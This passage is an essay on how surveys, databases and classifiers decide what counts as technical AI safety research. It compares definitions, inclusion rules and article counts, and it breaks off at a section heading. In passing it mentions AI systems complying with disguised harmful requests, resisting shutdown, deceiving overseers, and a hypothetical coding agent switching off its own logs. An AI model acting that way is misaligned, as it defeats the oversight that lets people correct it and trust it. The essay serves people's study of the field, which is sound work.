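# What counts as technical AI safety in overviews of the field

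## Field overviews and the points at which they include or exclude work

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves that aims to keep those systems from causing harm. The field is young and its boundaries are vague. In *How we define AI safety tools*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, notes that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories, and no widely accepted standard for what it includes. Anyone who wants to know how big the field is, or what its researchers work on, therefore relies on field overviews, which are surveys, systematic reviews, databases or annual round-ups that claim to describe AI safety research as a whole. The people who compile an overview go through the literature and decide which work to include.

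New researchers use overviews to find a topic and people to talk to. Officials use them to learn which risks evidence supports, and reporters use them for numbers. In April 2024, for instance, Semafor reported a Georgetown count of safety articles under the headline *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

### Six overviews

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, sorts papers and blog posts into research agendas (lines of work that share methods, aims or people). The compilers call it "shallow" partly because they spent only about two hours on each entry.

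In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) ran a systematic review, with fixed search queries and fixed criteria for excluding papers. They used the resulting 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, to argue that safety research has always been about much more than existential risk.

ETO's *Research Almanac* is a public dashboard of statistics on English-language research and has a page on AI safety. The almanac uses a classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically, to identify which articles count as AI safety research.

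*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an academic survey for newcomers, divides alignment research into learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift (when a system receives inputs unlike its training data), assurance and governance.

The *International AI Safety Report* is for governments. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, reviews evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

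*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a meeting on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries looked for research priorities they could agree on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in August 2026, with contributors from organisations including Shanghai AI Lab, India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and the UK's AI Security Institute.

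The six overviews have different purposes. Ji and colleagues survey alignment and discuss the rest of safety only where it borders alignment, and the Singapore participants were choosing priorities, so a gap in either document may reflect its purpose rather than a view of what safety is. The overviews also differ greatly in how much work they include. The Almanac's page on AI safety counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 by authors at US organisations, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or more than 9,000 a year. Arb Research went through twelve months of papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700 links.

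### The vocabulary

Alignment is the term closest to safety, and people often use the two interchangeably. Ji and colleagues define it as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, though they concede that no definition is universally accepted. In one of their border cases, a system helps a terrorist design a pathogen. The system does exactly what its user intends, so it is aligned in one sense, but it is plainly not safe. Alignment research also focuses more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities, meaning what it can do, as measured by general tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill.

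Several of the terms name methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or properties, such as robustness. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare outputs from a model, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which output they would prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that RLHF is appealing because a person can recognise a good answer to a complex language task more easily than write one. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. A chatbot lacks robustness if it refuses a harmful request stated plainly but complies when the user disguises the same request.

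Interpretability research studies how a model gets from input to output. Older work mostly highlighted the parts of an input that had the largest effect on the output, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the computation inside the model causally. Evaluations test what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether a language model will produce hate speech or instructions for synthesising a dangerous chemical. Agent foundations, by contrast, is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, goals and decision-making, much of it published on forums. One of its standard problems is corrigibility, or how to build a system that has no incentive to resist shutdown or a change to its objectives.

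AI ethics and AI governance are larger fields that overlap with technical AI safety. AI ethics research studies fairness, bias, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems. AI governance deals with the rules and institutions around AI, including government regulation, company policies, outside audits and international agreements. A paper on fairness may still propose a training method, and a paper on governance may propose a technique for checking a model.

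### Five stages at which a paper can drop out

An overview can leave out a paper because of how it defines the field, which sources it searches, how it screens the results, how it groups the remaining papers into topics, or whether it takes corrections from outside readers.

Suppose university researchers post an English-language preprint about a chatbot that repeats ethnic stereotypes. Users can elicit the stereotypes with trick phrasing, so the researchers retrain the chatbot with RLHF until most of the tricks stop working. They mention in passing that the retrained model also scores slightly higher on a general-knowledge test. In their introduction, they discuss the people the chatbot insults today and don't mention future systems.

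Arb Research counts technical work intended to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. The preprint probably doesn't meet the condition that the systems be future ones, and perhaps not the condition that the effects be large. ETO ordinarily counts research on undesired bias and on adversarial inputs, so the preprint should qualify there, although ETO treats articles that lean heavily on benchmark gains as less likely to qualify. Ji and colleagues could include it too, because they place fairness under "ethicality", one of their four objectives of alignment. Whether it falls within the scope of the *International AI Safety Report* depends on the edition. The 2025 edition addressed bias, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they point to a United Nations scientific panel as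 one of the bodies that look at the broader concerns.

A paper that fits an overview's definition can still be left out if it isn't in the sources the compilers search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work that normally leave out preprints. A preprint could still be included through snowball sampling, in which reviewers follow citation links from a few known papers (here 11 influential ones). For the search to find a journal paper, its title, abstract or author keywords had to include a term beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" together with a term for AI or machine learning. The search would miss a paper that used only words like "bias" and "harm" in those fields instead of the required safety terms.

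Overviews also exclude papers because of their dates, regardless of content. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023, so it could not include a preprint from February 2025, however well it fits. If the same preprint were from February 2023, it would be too early for the latest *Shallow review*, whose window opens on 30 November 2024. Within that window, Arb Research considered every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), and a year of Twitter. The Almanac currently covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

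The 2025 Singapore Consensus drew mainly on other people's syntheses, including the *International AI Safety Report* and earlier lists of research priorities, some of them from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. A topic missing from those sources could still be included, but only if a participant noticed the gap and suggested it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened 2,666 papers from databases and 117 from snowballing, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and kept about one in seven. They dropped papers whose main focus was not AI, papers whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI, and papers too tied to one application to offer general lessons. The motivation test is hard to apply to the stereotype paper, which aims to stop a chatbot from insulting people. Two careful screeners could easily disagree about whether that amounts to a need for *safe* AI,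 and the answer might depend on whether the paper uses the word. At ETO, nobody would read the paper at this stage, because staff annotated only a sample of articles and a classifier built from that work sorts the rest. When a case is unclear, ETO assumes that the article does not qualify.

Overviews also have to group the papers that pass screening, and the stereotype paper fits several categories. Ji and colleagues place RLHF under learning from feedback, training against trick inputs under learning under distribution shift, and tests for social harms under assurance. Arb Research reduces the problem by letting work appear under several headings, a few of which begin with "other". But it groups work by research agenda, and a single paper by two people who then move on to something else does not obviously belong to one.

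Grouping also affects how large each kind of work looks. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment that most AI companies make to their models. The compilers list 16 outputs for the part of this work done after a model's initial training, where the stereotype paper would fit best. They list 44 for sparse coding, one technique within interpretability. The length of a list is therefore a very poor measure of effort, though the compilers label every list "some outputs".

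Overviews differ a good deal in when outsiders can suggest corrections. Before publication, Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to subject-matter experts, then to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Arb Research also got expert feedback before publication, but it promises to add anything big that readers later say is missing. In the forum post announcing *AI Alignment*, Ji and colleagues also asked readers to point out missing references.

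Comments can catch serious mistakes. One commenter on the 2025 *Shallow review* reported that the titles of the three outputs listed for their own group appeared to be made up, and that the link to a critique listed beside them led to a placeholder address. The commenter suspected that text from a language model had slipped through. Arb Research told another reader that its team had written the review entirely by themselves and had documented where they used such models. The commenter who reported the errors was reading the post and knew the group's papers, but comments are less likely to recover work whose authors don't read the post. The stereotype paper could stay off the list if its authors publish at fairness conferences and don't follow alignment forums, because they may never learn that the list exists.

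### Why the boundary matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that whether a paper is labelled safety research has consequences, even if the people who need it can find it either way. The limits of a discipline shape what its members feel obliged to read, whom they work with and which lines of research they take seriously. They also influence whom officials and journalists treat as experts. These effects grow stronger once journals, departments and funding bodies build the limits into their own structure, and they then influence decisions about which research to support.

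They say that any effect on actual harm is indirect, through choices about research priorities and expert advice, and they don't measure it. Their argument rests on general findings about academic disciplines, which may not apply to overviews, because a list influences people only if they use it. The 2024 news story is at least one case of use. According to Semafor, the Georgetown researchers had chosen a broad definition that went beyond existential risks, but the headline was still about how little research there was. A narrower definition would have made the number even smaller. ETO acknowledges that, with a broad definition, readers who care mainly about longer-term dangers may be looking at figures for a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

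### How the label widened

Usage of the term has been mixed for some time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that helped to set the early technical agenda, was about accidents, which it described as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a second sense, centred on catastrophe from future systems, is as old as the phrase. Politicians then broadened the term. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias among the harms that safety should address, as Wang (2024) describes in *Contesting AI Safety*. In November 2023, at the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of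 "AI Safety"*, called her definition carefully worded. Some safety researchers welcomed the expansion and others objected. The *International AI Safety Report* has since narrowed its scope. It covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues had removed all four a year later.

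## Written definitions of AI safety research and what each admits

Some written definitions of AI safety research include any research that aims to reduce harm. Others include only work on a particular type of system or disaster. A few depend on why the researchers did the work. Most mix these approaches, and authors don't always follow their own definitions when they sort papers.

### Harm as the only test

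Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the widest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Research on chatbots that produce hate speech counts as much as research on AI-assisted terrorism, because it doesn't matter how large the harm is or when the system is built. The definition includes development, so it also covers harm that occurs before anyone uses the system, such as the environmental cost of training or the use of artists' work as training data without their consent.

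They expect many safety researchers to agree with the Safety Conception on hearing it, but they object that the same researchers often apply something narrower. They describe this gap using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are using, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they apply the word to particular cases. For example, members of a hiring committee may sincerely believe that they choose candidates for teaching ability while in practice they choose by publication count.

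Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two habits that make practice depart from the professed concept. One is to treat safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2021 defined machine-learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They also quote an introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo explained that the research is motivated by the worry that people might build agents far more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with human ones. Wikipedia's article on AI safety includes both concepts. It defines the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks".

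The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying a system's hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. Many authors suggest only that AI researchers could learn from this discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize a stronger claim, which they call the Engineering Conception, that work belongs to AI safety only to the extent that it uses engineering methods. This would exclude Nick Bostrom's theoretical arguments about what advanced systems would want, attempts to quantify the risk they pose, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. The two narrow conceptions also conflict with each other, because much of the theory behind the fear of catastrophe isn't engineering.

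The evidence for this is quotations from prominent people and organisations, which show that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is. Some of the quotations are also compatible with the Safety Conception, because "emphasis" and "particularly concerned" can describe priorities within a field, just as a medical school can emphasise heart disease and still consider dermatology part of medicine.

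### The argument for adopting it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then turn from how people use the term to how they should use it. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means deciding what a concept is for and looking for the version that best serves that purpose. They give the concept of AI safety two purposes, which are to explain why the standard examples of safety research belong to one field and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

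What unites AI safety research is hard to explain. A philosopher may ask whether agents in general have reasons to seek power, while a machine-learning researcher builds a detector for unusual inputs. They share no methods, but both aim to prevent harm from AI, which is the aim in the Safety Conception. The Catastrophic Conception explains the field less well because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and questions about robustness or interpretability are as much about those models as about later ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely the text it learned from, so a boundary between them would separate problems with one cause. In their view, a concept wider than theirs would also fail, because it would include projects with no connection to harm and nothing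 would unite them.

To compare how definitions of AI safety would work in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people choose projects by how much harm they can expect them to prevent, and officials consult experts on the same basis. The community in the Catastrophic Scenario considers only future catastrophes, and the one in the Engineering Scenario considers only projects with engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these two communities to prevent less harm than the first, because each restriction removes options that might have been good.

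They support this by considering how researchers justify their work. Suppose two teams run nearly identical experiments on a current chatbot. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the work counts as AI safety only with the extra premise that its lessons will carry over to future systems. The team that states that premise will usually be the one that already worries about catastrophe, so the label depends on the researchers' beliefs even when their contributions are the same. They also worry that companies could talk about far-off disaster to look responsible while resisting rules that would affect them now.

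The comparison of communities is the weakest part of the case. The Safe Scenario does better almost by assumption, because its members choose projects on merit. A definition settles who belongs to the field but cannot make them choose that way, and a community that adopted the Safety Conception could still fund whatever is fashionable. If a community dealt only with catastrophes, it could leave present harms to the AI ethics researchers who already work on them, and together the two groups might do quite well. The comparison also assumes that someone can estimate the value of very different projects on one scale, which is hard when one project reduces discrimination in lending and another reduces a small chance of disaster. The explanatory argument is stronger because it depends on none of these assumptions.

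Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risk would get less attention. They say that in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophic risk loses only its automatic priority and will still rank first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect it won't. A reader who disagrees with that suspicion can still accept their definition, but a funder who distrusts everyone's estimates might prefer to reserve some money for a neglected problem.

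Besides their recommendations on vocabulary, they want research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, AI companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to support projects that never mention existential risk.

### Whether so wide a field guides anyone

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list several kinds of work that the Safety Conception rules out, in reply to the objection that it excludes very little because nearly everything worth doing in AI reduces harm somehow. Questions about who may legitimately exercise power through AI aren't questions about harm reduction. Work on accountability is mainly about justice for people whom a system has already harmed. Some researchers value transparency for its own sake, and others study how AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation. A project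 can also belong to several fields at once.

The list shows that the definition has some content, but it mostly helps with philosophy and is of little use for sorting machine-learning papers. For example, a more accurate tumour detector misses fewer cancers, and its developers could fairly say that they aimed to prevent harm. Whether the paper is safety research then depends on what "aimed at" means. If it refers to stated purpose, a paper can qualify with one sentence in its introduction. If it refers to likely effect, the person sorting the papers has to judge the effects of thousands of methods in fields they may not know.

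In a later paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) discuss breadth without defending a definition of their own. They accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that boundaries affect funding, expertise and regulation, but they want to describe how the meaning of "safe" has changed. They start from the definition used in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The word "unacceptable" matters because engineers can rarely remove a risk entirely and have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

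Fearnley and Habli take their framework from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm tend to expand. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term spread sideways to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and downwards to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has expanded in both directions. It has spread downwards to include effects on users' moods and general mental wellbeing, whereas engineers used to consider only injury and severe psychological damage. It has also spread sideways to include systemic injustice and existential risk.

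Measured against safety science, concerns about extinction and bias are both additions, although people who focus on one sometimes treat the other as the late arrival. This result depends on the baseline, which Fearnley and Habli chose partly because it is clear, and which they admit is not the only one in safety science. They also note that some of the change they describe is a difference between safety in general and AI safety. Their comparison therefore can't establish that AI safety researchers themselves once held the older view.

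Their paper cites two critics who complain that the field is too broadly defined to give guidance. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti, in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, compared this to asking the US workplace-safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. A defender of the broad usage replied in Semafor that the academics and company teams who first worked on safe algorithms had always defined safety broadly, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow the definition.

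Fearnley and Habli also see gains in the expansion. In some industries a developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" could refer to injury, discrimination or loss of control, the developer has to say which harms the argument covers and who is exposed to them. But they warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach could make the concept meaningless in practice. They would keep even an imperfect distinction between safety, ethics and governance so that people know who is responsible for what.

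In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) proposes his own definition. He interprets causation broadly to include the interconnected social and technological influences around a system, so very few harms are too indirect to count. He also interprets context broadly, to include both the street where a sticker on a stop sign confuses a car and the stereotypes in a model's training data.

Chen objects to the broad label from the opposite side. He fears that if everyone concerned about AI's harms calls their work "safety", they will be limited to technical audits and risk mitigation, and will lose the means to challenge how AI companies extract data and labour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that researchers on social harms gain by joining the field, but some of them may lose more than they gain.

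On balance, the objection weakens the Safety Conception more as a rule for sorting papers than as an idea. A field such as public health can be broad and still have a clear purpose. But anyone who has to classify ten thousand papers needs further rules, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't supply any.

### The Almanac's intended functions and side effects

For the Research Almanac, ETO had to write a definition of AI safety research that staff could apply consistently. Staff tested drafts by labelling real articles, and ETO revised the wording over several rounds. The final version covers research "focused on" making AI systems carry out their "intended functions" in real-world use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. The reasoning is that a system may do well in the laboratory and then face different data, stricter requirements or malicious users.

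ETO explains almost every phrase of its definition. "Focused on" means that safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. The connection to safety also has to be direct. An article about methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably counts, but one that argues for utilitarianism probably doesn't, even if a developer might someday build on it. General improvements in accuracy or efficiency probably don't count either.

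Developers seldom write down everything they intend, so ETO interprets "intended function" by assuming, unless there is evidence otherwise, that they don't intend what a reasonable outsider would condemn. Designers of self-driving cars don't intend the cars to kill people, and designers of credit-scoring systems don't intend them to discriminate illegally by race. A discriminatory credit score is therefore a malfunction, and research that fixes it is safety research. This lets ETO include work on bias without a theory of justice. The approach works less well for harm that somebody does intend. If a government builds a surveillance system to find dissidents and it finds them, the system performs its intended function, and it isn't clear that the harm is a side effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would cover that case without difficulty.

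Side effects have to result directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not count, though it easily fits the Safety Conception.

Below the definition, ETO lists topics that ordinarily count:

- robustness, explainability, and alignment with human values and intentions
- reward specification, which is research on giving a system the right goal when the goal is hard to state
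- undesired bias, and methods that build a specific, defined notion of fairness into a system
- monitoring and control, and testing and verification in the setting where people will use the system
- measures around the system, such as user training, developers' practices and some governance
- systems that can work with people

The topics that ordinarily don't count are a more surprising collection:

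- theoretical or normative argument about what fairness or ethics requires
- most privacy-preserving machine learning
- research agendas, and studies of AI research itself
- the use of AI against safety problems in other fields, such as crime or computer intrusion

ETO excludes privacy because it is interested in how deployed systems perform. It treats privacy work as part of producing inputs responsibly, and counts such work only if it directly affects how the finished system behaves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, list breaches of privacy among the subjects that clearly belong to safety. Users can sometimes extract private information from a model after release, which looks like a side effect even by ETO's standard, and the word "most" leaves room for such cases.

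On a plain reading, ETO's rule against research agendas excludes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" from its statistics on the field, which is odd because that paper helped to create the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophers' worries about existential risk into a technical agenda with five problems, including reward hacking and the oversight of systems that are hard to supervise. The rule makes some sense for an almanac meant to count results and not plans, and a handful of agendas would hardly change the totals.

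### Future systems and large effects

Arb Research's *Shallow review* counts only technical work against large, unintended harm from future systems. The compilers describe this as work on restraining capabilities, following instructions, aligning values, controlling systems and becoming aware of risks. The word "unintended" excludes a lot, including work to stop terrorists from using chatbots to cause harm, because the terrorists intend that harm.

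The compilers leave out misuse, policy and strategy, open-source intelligence, society's resilience to AI, indirect risks, AI rights and general capability evaluations. They also leave out "technical policy" and products, such as standards, legislation, high-security data centres and automated cybersecurity. They admit that all of this is relevant to the overall risk. They also ignore most work on restraining capabilities, even though their own description of the field includes it.

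The review's contents depart from the list in several places. Six outputs under a heading on weapons of mass destruction test whether models have dangerous biological or chemical knowledge, which people usually test for because they fear somebody will misuse it. Another heading, with five outputs, covers safeguards that survive malicious retraining of open models. The review also lists 34 outputs under capability evaluations and 13 under tests of autonomy. Five more appear under "AGI metrics", a very general kind of capability evaluation that the compilers describe as measuring progress towards full human-level generality. One of the review's largest divisions is about understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models, so its scope is not limited to future systems.

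Some of this can be defended. A test for dangerous knowledge can warn people about a system before anyone misuses it, so it could pass as "risk awareness". The compilers may have used "general capabilities evals" to mean ordinary school-style tests of knowledge and reasoning. The AGI metrics are harder to defend. Haslanger's distinction fits rather well here, because the compilers profess one concept but seem to apply another, closer to "what people in the AI safety community worked on this year". That concept may be more useful to a newcomer who wants to find collaborators, but it means that nobody can predict the review's contents from its definition.

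Other definitions are based on risk and include misuse. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers into one class each by title and abstract, and argued that the definitions given to the model were the study's main design decision. Silva defines safety as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons-related assistance and catastrophe. Silva
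 classes discrimination and loss of privacy as AI ethics, and robustness and explanation for narrow or already deployed models as reliability, although ETO counts both robustness and explanation as safety.

Silva adopted this narrow definition as a critic, to measure what it covers. The definition selected 2,182 papers, about 3% of the total, and only eight of them mentioned race. The count is low partly because the sorting rule puts papers mainly about racial bias in the ethics class. But a paper on alignment or misuse could still mention race in passing without being excluded, and almost none did.

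*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* differs from the *Shallow review* on nearly every exclusion, even though its participants also describe their subject as technical. Societal resilience is one of its four main areas, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Its priorities include AI tools that favour defenders against cyberattack, screening of commercial DNA orders, and methods that stop image models from producing fake nudes. By contrast, Arb Research ignores automated cybersecurity, and ETO doesn't ordinarily count AI that detects intrusions.

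### Why the researchers did the work

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) give the clearest written test for classifying research as AI safety by its motive. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare the organisations that work on TAI safety, and hoped others would build on the data.

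Riedel and Deibel's database includes a paper only if it is directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well and says something substantial about that challenge. The paper doesn't have to mention transformative AI, because Riedel and Deibel didn't want to penalise researchers whose colleagues would find the subject strange. There was far too much relevant work to include all of it, so they excluded any paper that somebody would probably have written even without any concern about transformative AI. This rules out most papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), because people study them for capabilities and for near-term safety.

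Riedel and Deibel also require that the content be about safety, not just about what AI can do, and that the intended readers be researchers. They don't require peer review, but they include a blog post only if it has become notable. They generally exclude work on self-driving cars and include work on the foundations of decision theory for very general AI. They then divide the included work into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of systems, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and strategy.

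*TAI Safety Research*, a dataset on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, gives text classifiers the task of deciding whether papers belong to the same category. One paper presents a more stable way to train control systems and reports "robustness to observational noise", but it is labelled as not safety research.

A researcher who commented on Riedel and Deibel's post noted that the database included AugMix, a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, but not another from the same year, also with Hendrycks as first author, that had four times as many citations. The main difference, according to the commenter, was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. A compiler who can't tell what motivated a paper may judge it by the employer's reputation instead, which would hurt junior PhD students in particular.

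Riedel conceded a bias towards organisations with a declared safety focus, but not towards large ones. He added the missing papers but expected to drop them later, and said that by the same reasoning he would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too. The commenter thought this standard was too strict, because most of the included papers from DeepMind and from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, would also fail the counterfactual test. The commenter also argued that a paper isn't irrelevant just because a similar one would probably have appeared within three years.

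Riedel explained that "motivated" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely, compared with other topics, to lead to safety results, not to the authors' private reasons. That test is more defensible, but it is no longer really about motive, and it requires the technical judgement that he said he and Deibel lacked. He asked for a better rule that would be just as quick to apply, but the commenter didn't have one.

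The result of the counterfactual test also changes over time. A method may start with a few people who worry about powerful future systems and then turn out to improve products. Once companies would develop it anyway, new papers on it fail the test. RLHF is a plausible example, since many company staff now use it or something like it. As safety researchers persuade more people, the database would record less of the resulting work.

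### Six invented papers

Six hypothetical cases show how far the definitions diverge. In the first, a bank's researchers change a credit-scoring model so that it stops rejecting qualified applicants of one race, and they publish in English. A university team improves RLHF so that chatbots flatter users less, without mentioning future systems. A forum post proves that a certain kind of agent has no incentive to resist shutdown. A Chinese standards body publishes, in Chinese, tests of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. To support a treaty on very powerful AI, another team devises a way for inspectors to check how much training a data centre's chips have done. A company builds a monitor that stops its coding agent from switching off its own logs, and describes the monitor only in an internal memo.

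| Invented paper | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | ETO | *Shallow review* | Riedel and Deibel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring fix | In | In | Out: not about future systems | Out: likely without concern about transformative AI |
| RLHF improvement | In | In | Doubtful by the definition, in by the contents | Probably out, for the same reason |
| Corrigibility proof on a forum | In | Subject fits, but a post is unlikely to be in the data | In | In, if the post is notable |
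| Chinese-language standard | In, if a standard is research | Out: English articles only | Out: standards | Probably out: regulators want such tests anyway |
| Chip-verification method | In | Probably out: closer to policy | Out: "technical policy" | In, as meta safety |
| Unpublished company monitor | In | Out: no article to find | Out: public information only | Out: not written for the research community |

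These are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change a few. The six papers were chosen because they are borderline, so the disagreement is larger than it would be for six drawn at random. Even so, ETO's definition and Riedel and Deibel's have no paper in common, though both are meant to cover AI safety.

Overviews can omit work for different reasons. ETO and Arb Research both count the company monitor's subject as AI safety, and the monitor is missing from their overviews only because nobody outside the company can read about it. Arb Research leaves out the credit-scoring fix because of its subject, although the fix is easy to find.

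Small changes in how a paper is written or published would reverse some of the verdicts. If the corrigibility proof were also posted as an English preprint, ETO would be more likely to count it. If the RLHF paper added a paragraph about future systems that deceive their overseers, it would fit Arb Research's definition more clearly, even with the same experiments and results. Riedel and Deibel might still reject it, because companies want chatbots to flatter less anyway.

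## How searches, classifiers and hand selection turn a definition into a list

Two teams can adopt the same definition of AI safety and still publish different lists, because readers can disagree about which articles fit it. In a small test, ETO staff labelled articles as safety research or not, and other researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown centre that houses ETO, independently labelled 256 of them. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, the labels matched 75% of the time, so the readers disagreed about 64 articles. Some of the agreement was due to chance, because two people who each marked a random third of the articles as safety research would still agree on more than half.

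These readers had the same titles and abstracts in front of them. The compilers of different overviews usually don't.

### From 2,806 labelled articles to a classifier

The Research Almanac draws on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. A first set of models picks out the articles on AI. ETO trained these models on arXiv papers, which authors and editors tag by subject, and runs them only on articles with an English title or abstract. The safety classifier runs only on the articles these models select. The first models could exclude a proof about when an agent would resist shutdown if its vocabulary looks more like economics than AI.

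ETO had more than a million AI articles, too many for staff to read, so it used weak supervision, in which people write rough rules that label articles in bulk. Staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. ETO mixed these with 15,000 unmarked AI articles and split the collection into 15% for developing the rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training.

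ETO developed 83 simple rules, or labelling functions. Of these, 69 look for particular words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. One might, for instance, label an article as safety research if the abstract contains "adversarial examples". The other 14 label an article according to which group of similarly worded articles it belongs to. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 labels a rule gave matched the staff's.

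A rule that is wrong a quarter of the time is unreliable by itself, but articles received labels from about five rules on average, and the rules contradicted each other on only about one article in ten. Software combined these labels into one "weak" label per article, so called because no person had checked it. ETO trained the classifier on the weak labels and then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the database.

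This saves a great deal of reading, but the classifier has the same gaps as the rules. If researchers begin to write about "scheming" after ETO has finished its rules, an article on scheming can qualify only through its other words. ETO also mentions publication year as one clue that might separate safety research from other work. If a recent date makes an article more likely to count, the Almanac will report some growth in safety research even if researchers have been writing about the same things all along.

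In the final test, 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected belonged (its precision), and it selected 79.8% of the articles that belonged (its recall). ETO's staff judged which articles belonged, and a second reader would sometimes have agreed with the classifier instead.

### The Almanac's totals

In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022 and estimated that they made up 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported about 1.2 million AI articles for those years, which makes the share closer to 2.5%. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, again about 2% of AI research.

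The current edition covers 2019–2024 and implies a total of about 56,000 safety articles. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research in that period, which would mean about 2 million AI articles. On these figures, safety's share is now nearer 3%.

The two periods share five years, so the increase from 30,000 to 45,000 is the number of articles from 2023 minus the number from 2017, plus or minus any changes to the database in the meantime. It does not represent 50% growth in a year. ETO also warns that data for the most recent two years may be incomplete.

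If the classifier were as accurate on the whole database as it was in the test, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles would belong, and it would have missed about 8,000 others, for a true total of about 41,000. Because the errors would nearly cancel out, 45,000 would be close enough for a rough count. But anyone using the collection to study what safety researchers work on would be including about 12,000 unrelated articles.

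### Why small errors matter in a small field

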